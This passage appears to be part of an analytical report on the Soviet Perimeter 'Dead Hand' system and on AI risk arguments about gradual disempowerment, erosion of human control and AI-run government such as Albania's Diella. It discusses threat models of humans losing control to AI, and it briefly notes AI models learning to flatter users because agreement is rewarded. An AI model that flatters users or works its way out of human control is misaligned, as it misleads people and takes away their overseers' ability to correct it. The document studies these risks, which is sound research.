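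The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. The next table compares Blair's account of the test with the steps of a real launch.

| Step | In a real attack | In the 1984 test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The General Staff sends the coded message | A simulated war room in Leningrad sent it |
| Checks | Sensors detect explosions, and the line to the General Staff is dead | There were no explosions to detect |
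| Order | The bunker transmits the launch order | A radio station near Moscow transmitted it |
| Relay | Command rockets take off and broadcast the order | An SS-20 rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia |
| Launch | Missiles leave their silos | An SS-18 missile flew from Kazakhstan towards Kamchatka |

American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but at first they seemed unremarkable. Blair learned how they were connected from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The test is good evidence that a rocket could pass an order to a missile thousands of kilometres from Moscow. It does not show who or what would have decided to send the order in a war, and the witnesses disagree about this.

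### How much was automatic

Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a report for the Pentagon. The next table compares four of the interviews with the later accounts.

| Witness or writer | Position | What launches the command rockets once the system is on |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, responsible for control systems | Sensors, with "no need for anyone to push a button" |
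| Danilevich, December 1992 | General Staff strategist | A person, because the high command rejected automatic launch |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Central Committee adviser | Either an order from the centre or sensors |
| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Not sensors, because the automatic trigger never went into service |
| Blair, October 1993 | Former American launch officer | A small team following mechanical procedures, with everything else automatic |
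| Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | The crew in the bunker, if they choose to |
| David Hoffman, 2009 | American journalist | The crew in the bunker |

Korobushin was probably better placed to know than almost anyone, but he had a reason to exaggerate. He was answering a question about Carter's directive and wanted to persuade an American that killing the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Kataev also described the automatic trigger six months later, though his account is weaker support than it seems. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but Kataev had taken part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office.

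On the other side, Surikov was describing his own project's failure, and few people would invent that. Danilevich said independently that automatic launch was "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war", and that the idea went no further. He was not entirely consistent, since earlier in the same conversation he had described a rocket launching once seismic activity revealed a massive attack. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich had visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. He insisted that the crew "can" launch, stressing the word.

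Hoffman reached the same view in his book *The Dead Hand*. In remarks that Daily Kos (2009) reposted, he says Soviet planners considered removing the men from the bunker, but found this too risky and kept them as a "human firewall". But Yarynich was one of Hoffman's main sources, and the reference chapter also draws on Yarynich and Blair, so several published accounts rely on the same few people.

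The deployed system therefore probably had a crew. Hines concludes more cautiously that the automatic trigger was designed and perhaps prototyped, but that it is unclear whether anyone ever fully deployed it. The question is still open, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that Steven Zaloga, a historian of Soviet missiles, and Blair, in a later article, took the opposite view.

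The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an engineer could fairly call a system automatic if the only people in it turn a key when a light comes on. The officers would be underground, possibly quite junior, and unable to ask anyone whether the sensors were right. They would also have been trained to follow a checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in their place, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His uncertainty is some evidence that the crew had a real choice, though they would have had little information to base it on.

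### The trigger that Akhromeev refused

Surikov gave the only detailed account of how the automatic design was rejected. He told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the sensors and trigger. He said he had presented the concept to his institute's director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, and that both had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

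If this is right, weapons designers and builders wanted the automatic trigger, but the officers who would have had to use it opposed it. Other interviewees also said that Soviet industry often supplied weapons the armed forces had not asked for. But Surikov is the only source for the names and the order of events, and Hines and colleagues wrote up his interview from notes. Akhromeev had died in 1991 and could not confirm the account. It is also strange that Korobushin, who supposedly advised against the trigger, had told Hines nine months before Surikov's interview that it existed and worked. He may have been using the name Dead Hand for the version with a crew.

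The date of the refusal is also uncertain. Hines inferred that it came after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. But Baklanov did not become a Central Committee secretary until 1988, about three years after Perimeter entered service. Surikov may have given Baklanov his later title. Yarynich put the rejections before 1985 and said there had been several automatic designs.

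*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a version of Perimeter that worked by a timer. Leaders would have switched it on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched unless the leaders sent an order to stop within a set period. They could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but a broken cable could have blocked their order. The high command apparently rejected this design because of the danger that nobody would be able to halt it. The system instead had a crew in the bunker, so losing contact with Moscow was not enough to start a war.

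### A deterrent that nobody knew about

The obvious purpose of such a system is to deter an attack. A threat to retaliate has a commitment problem, because leaders who have already lost their country gain nothing by destroying another one. A machine or a crew with standing orders makes the threat more believable, but only to an enemy who knows about it.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and neither had the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time. If American planners had believed that killing the Soviet leadership would give them an 80 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, they would not have known that Perimeter had cut that chance to 10 per cent. They would have been as tempted to attack as before, and far more likely to be killed in the retaliation. Yarynich later called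 the secrecy "utter stupidity", West Hawaii Today reports.

Perimeter was secret partly because Soviet officers feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it if they knew how it worked. Soviet leaders also had other ways to threaten retaliation. Danilevich said they announced that they would answer even a single nuclear weapon with their full force, although in reality they would have met to discuss what to do. Perimeter might have made such announcements truer, but not more convincing, because it was secret. A wish to deter therefore explains the system badly. The fear of being unable to retaliate explains it better, as it does the secret American instructions to commanders under Eisenhower.

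### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". If a radar showed something ambiguous, leaders who feared losing their only chance to retaliate might fire at once. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, because someone would still be able to answer a real attack.

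The logic is sound. Suppose leaders think a warning has a one in ten chance of being real. Launching then carries a nine in ten chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, while waiting carries a one in ten chance of suffering an attack they may be unable to answer. Perimeter makes an unanswered attack less likely and doesn't change the risk of launching on a false alarm, so it should make waiting more attractive. It is also much easier to confirm an explosion at home than a launch on the other side of the world. This explanation also accounts for the secrecy, since Perimeter could have this effect without the Americans knowing about it.

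The evidence that Perimeter made waiting safe is weaker. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were speaking more than twenty years afterwards, and Yarynich was proud of a system he had helped to build. Korobushin told Hines that the control system could pass a decision from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds, and asked why the country would have spent billions of roubles on that if it had not meant to launch before the warheads landed. Soviet planners could have wanted to be able both to wait and to launch quickly, but they kept the ability to launch quickly even though they would have needed it less if Perimeter had made waiting safe.

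Perimeter also created a risk of launching by mistake. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis. That reduces the risk in peacetime, but a crisis is when communications might fail for reasons other than a nuclear strike, such as a conventional attack, and when a nuclear accident would look most like the start of a war. Perimeter therefore makes a patient leader safer if its checks work and he remembers to switch it off.

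### The American command rockets

The idea of a rocket that broadcasts a launch order was American. The Emergency Rocket Communications System kept a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters ready in Missouri from the late 1960s until 1991. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union built the same type of system after the United States did.

In the American system, a commander had to order the launch of a rocket, which broadcast a message to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos. The crews then had to check the message and act on it, whereas the Soviet signal could go straight to the missiles. The American rockets also had no sensors to help decide whether to send the message.

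The United States relied on people to act if the president was dead. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air day and night, with a general on board and equipment for launching missiles from the air, and presidents gave some commanders authority in advance. Blair called this America's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". A general in an aircraft would have known more than a lieutenant in a bunker and could have talked to more people, but he also had more power to start a war by himself. Soviet leaders had worked hard to keep that power from their officers, so they had good reason to prefer a system that gave it to a crew only after sensors had been triggered and a telephone line had gone dead.

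### Perimeter today

Russia kept Perimeter after the Cold War. In 2009 Yarynich said it was continually being upgraded, while ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* described it as still in place but on lower alert. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Thompson it was "just another cog in the machine". General Sergei Karakaev, who commanded the rocket forces, confirmed in a Russian newspaper interview in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it had been improved. But he worried that if the United States put medium-range missiles back in Europe, few Russian missiles might survive for Perimeter to launch.

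Russian politicians now sometimes mention Perimeter as a threat. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded Donald Trump during an online quarrel how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that it did not exist. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. Yarynich had wanted Russia to publicize the system as a deterrent, but presumably in more detail than these threats give. Outsiders still do not know how many people are in the chain, what the sensors measure or who can switch the system on.

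### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact until a president might be unable to detect an attack, decide and give an order before it was too late. They suggested that the United States might need a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses fixed in advance, that would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces itself.

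The article's title called for a "Dead Hand", but the system it described would have been more drastic than Perimeter. Perimeter is designed to launch only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas a system meant to compensate for shrinking warning time would have to launch on warning, before the warheads landed and without the president. A false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 would then be dangerous in itself, because no officer would have time to notice that the radars were detecting no missiles.

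Warning times could shrink, as Lowther and McGiffin argued, but submarines at sea and a sturdier command system would reduce the need for a faster decision, as they do with launch on warning. A learning system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, only simulations based on their designers' guesses about what an attack would look like.

Luke O'Brien replied on the same website in September that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, also rejected the idea that month. He was as keen on military AI as anyone there, but said that nuclear command and control was the one area that made him pause.

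## What writers on AI risk draw from these cases

Lowther and McGiffin proposed giving a machine one enormous decision, but many writers on AI risk worry more about a long series of small ones that each seem sensible at the time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

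### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments mostly serve people, though imperfectly and not inherently. People influence them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A ruler who treats the population badly enough loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to fire on crowds.

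Competition also pushes leaders to hand decisions to AI. A firm whose managers approve every decision will lose business to a rival that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, and governments face similar pressure from other states. AI officials may appeal to rulers because systems that work as intended take no bribes and build no following of their own. Meanwhile, people have less reason to learn skills that a machine will soon have, so fewer could take the work back.

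Both kinds of steering weaken once firms and governments need fewer people. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work, and a state that is funded by taxes on AI companies can neglect its citizens with few consequences. Where a market or a government already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

Trouble in one area also spreads to others, for instance when companies spend their profits on lobbying. A remedy may move the problem elsewhere: if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete,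 plausible plan to prevent this.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a shorter argument, which they call the erosion of control, and put more weight on the harm that stopping would do. They argue that once AI systems run a business at their own speed, only more AI can keep up with them, and the staff forget how to do the work. Turning the systems off would then be like turning off the power grid. Governments could not remove AI from their defences either, because an army without it would be outmatched. Control passes to the machines through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

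### The history they use

Neither argument relies on much history. Kulveit and colleagues mention trading algorithms only in passing, and the body of their paper does not discuss currency pegs, budget triggers, credit scores or Perimeter. They list studying past technological transitions as future work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the erosion of control only with the power grid. Both arguments describe something very like the speed race in share trading, but neither examines that race.

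The main historical evidence in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its income from oil or similar sources and so needs little from its citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Rentier states make the paper's argument plausible, but they are disputed evidence for such a large claim.

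Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Their history is a useful warning to anyone who expects to keep influence just by owning shares. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, over several generations, and many of them stayed rich.

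### Perimeter as a binding threat

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes Perimeter as an automatic and largely irrevocable deterrent, and uses it to illustrate a danger in solving the commitment problem. Removing the human who could call off a threat makes the threat more believable, but then nobody can stop it if it is carried out by mistake.

The logic is sound, but Perimeter is a poor example of it. It probably had a crew, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) calls it semi-autonomous. It was also secret, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that secrecy would defeat the purpose of a deterrent.

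Hammond and colleagues' other example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is better. An American missile defence system mistook a British aircraft for a threat and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Hammond and colleagues observe that having a human in the loop does not guarantee control.

### The emperor's red brush

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) argues that a ruler can keep the formal right to decide after the real power has moved to whoever prepares the decisions. Its main example is Ming China, where the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could run the government himself. Over eight days in 1384, he reportedly received 1,660 documents raising 3,391 matters. If he worked twelve hours a day, he had less than two minutes for each matter.

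His successors relied on Grand Secretaries, who read each document and attached a slip of paper with a suggested reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply, which he did in red ink. He could write a different one, but to do that well he would have had to study the matter from the beginning. Niu quotes a complaint from the dynasty's official history that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Niu expects the same of an official who receives fluent drafts from an AI system. The official can blame the system for a draft he signs, but takes all the blame himself if he rejects it and gets the decision wrong.

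Niu adds two older cases. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried messages gained power by choosing which reports the emperor saw first, much as a search system determines which documents an official reads. Under the Qin, a minister brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and punished the officials who disagreed. Niu compares this with AI models that learn to agree with users because people reward agreement.

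In the Ming example, influence moved to the secretaries, but it is less clear that emperors lost control. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful secretary, dominated the government while the Wanli Emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his titles and confiscated his family's property. He later refused for years to fill vacant posts, and his officials could not make him. An emperor could still block and punish, though these are crude ways to govern. Emperors also often let palace eunuchs wield the red brush for them, which left the check on the secretaries to the eunuchs.

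Niu also tests whether digital government hides failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. With so few countries, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that better-run governments have fewer failures, which Niu accepts the data cannot rule out.

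### Do the old cases support the inference?

Leaders gave up discretion willingly at the Federal Reserve in 1979 and in Argentina in 1991. In share trading, competition worked much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and even the trading halts that regulators added were mostly automatic. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar forced pauses for AI systems that interact.

But the older rules were easier to correct. William Hsiao's panel could trace Social Security's double counting to the published formula. Nobody can find such an error by reading through a neural network, so testers have to try the network on many cases and may miss the unusual one that matters. Leaders could also repeal the older rules, or evade them as Congress did when it set its budget scorecards to zero.

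Even a rule that people can read can do harm for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, another of Niu's examples, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in half a year and was out of work for the other half appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could get a bill for benefits they had been entitled to. Critics explained this flaw publicly within months of the scheme's full launch. But the people billed had little influence and the government wanted the money, and it did not concede until late 2019 that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

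It also matters who loses control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. When banks adopted credit scores, loan officers lost control and directors gained it. Even many such cases would not show that humanity as a whole was losing control, unless the directors eventually lost it too.

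History cannot settle the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because institutions have always needed people. Legislators repealed the old rules, and voters and depositors put pressure on governments that could not manage without them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that even the cruellest past regimes relied on human beings. Past reversals are therefore weak evidence that people could reverse a handover to AI. But the prediction of how an institution would behave if it did not need people rests mainly on theory, because nobody has ever seen one.

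### Taking back a decision from an adviser

A learning system that only gives advice seems easier to abandon than a formula. An official can check the advice against a second system and decide each time whether to follow it, without any change in the law. When Argentina ended its currency peg, it had to rewrite contracts across the economy, but few contracts depend on which drafting software a ministry uses.

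An agency's workload may grow to match what an AI system can handle, which makes the system hard to switch off. Suppose an agency has 20 caseworkers who each decide 10 files a day. It adopts an AI adviser, keeps only five caseworkers, and now decides 1,000 files a day. If it switches the adviser off, the five can decide only 50, and the backlog grows by 950 files every day. The agency still has all its legal powers, but it would need to hire and train 95 more people to decide 1,000 files a day without the adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this entanglement.

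A handover to an adviser is also harder to notice. Congress knew it had indexed pensions because it had passed a law to do so. An official who changes half of the system's drafts in the first year and one in fifty by the fifth has never chosen to hand over her decisions. She may be right to trust the system more as it improves, but she can't judge that if she sees only the documents it selected. The supplier may also replace the model with a version that behaves differently under the same name.

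To address this, Niu proposes that the system record which documents it left out, that officials be required to examine the evidence before approving an important draft, and that every such draft come with a written case against it. These measures would slow the work down, partly by design, but Niu doubts that competing firms would adopt them unless regulators or government buyers required it. An easier test would be to have staff decide a random sample of files without the machine's help, which would maintain their skills and show how often they disagree with it.

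### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella had no legal authority of its own, even though its title suggested a complete handover.

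It also seems to have decided few contracts, if any, in its first year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, apparently from October 2026, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised procurement would begin to use AI that autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government press release, gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

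ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that built Diella had come under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations concern people at the agency and are not evidence that Diella itself favoured any bidder.

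The government has continued with the plan. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system that uses Diella, according to Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026). Diella introduced it in a video message that promised less bureaucracy and more transparency, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

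Distrust of officials seems to be the main reason for turning to a machine here, as Theodore Porter's account of impersonal rules would predict. But people who could be bribed still write the requirements for each contract, choose how to score the bids and maintain the software. If Diella begins to judge tenders, a dishonest bidder could approach them instead of the official who used to choose the winner. Centralised purchasing would also leave fewer people to watch, which would make an honest system easier to check but would also make corruption more profitable.

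### The critics' case

The economist Tyler Cowen called *Gradual Disempowerment* one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit a harmless person. He expects that AI systems will rarely unite in this way either, because they will have many different owners and will check one another.

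In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these objections and replies that the argument never depended on AI systems conspiring. He says that no single group was ever in charge, but human choices together shaped events, and powerful people needed the cooperation of others. He also doubts that owners would keep control of their AI systems, since an owner who insists on approving everything will lose to one who does not. Competition between AI systems would then make matters worse for people.

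Mowshowitz is right that Cowen's point about collusion misses the argument. Cowen's broader point is harder to dismiss, because usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet Congress protects their benefits more carefully than almost anyone else's. They vote, they have children who care about them, and everyone else hopes to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that societies built these protections when they needed their citizens, and that the protections might not last if that need ended. The disagreement is largely about how long laws and loyalties survive after the original reason for them is gone.

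*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people will stop earning wages but finds the economic part of the paper's argument "unconvincing as stated". People without wages could still live on shares in AI companies or on payments from the state. The paper answers that shareholders can lose power as the aristocrats did, and that state payments make people dependent on the state. This answer gives better support to the claim that people would lose influence than to the claim that they would become poor. A person with a comfortable income and no say has lost something important, but the paper needs further steps to show that she would starve.

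Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson from the decline of the aristocrats. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that few people regret it and suggests that a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. That depends on whether the AI systems that gained power had lives that mattered morally, and on whether people kept enough to live well. The aristocrats' decline looks harmless partly because they kept their legal rights and most of the gains went to other humans.

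### Famous cases

Writers on both sides choose their examples, and some acknowledge this. Niu says that the modern cases in *The Chancellor Trap* illustrate a mechanism and are not a representative sample, partly because failures leave a usable record only when they become public scandals. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say they chose nuclear history because the stakes are comparable and their readers already know it. These are good reasons to use a case as an illustration, but they do not show that the case is typical.

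Famous cases probably make automatic rules look more dangerous than they are. Argentina's currency board is better known than Bulgaria's because it ended in riots. Famous cases may also make handovers look easier to reverse than they are. Suppose governments and firms hand 1,000 decisions to automatic rules. In 900 cases the rules work quietly and nobody takes the decisions back, and in the other 100 they fail. If leaders take back 80 of those 100 decisions after a public fight, a historian who studies only the failures will find a reversal rate of 80 per cent, although the rate for all 1,000 decisions is 8 per cent.

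Many of the quiet 900 would be harmless. Few people want lift operators back, or want a clerk to sort their post by hand. But if the disempowerment argument is right, the 900 would also include the important handovers, because nobody would have had a reason to object to them at the time. A fairer test would be to take every decision that one government automated in a given decade, however dull, and find out who could still make it today.
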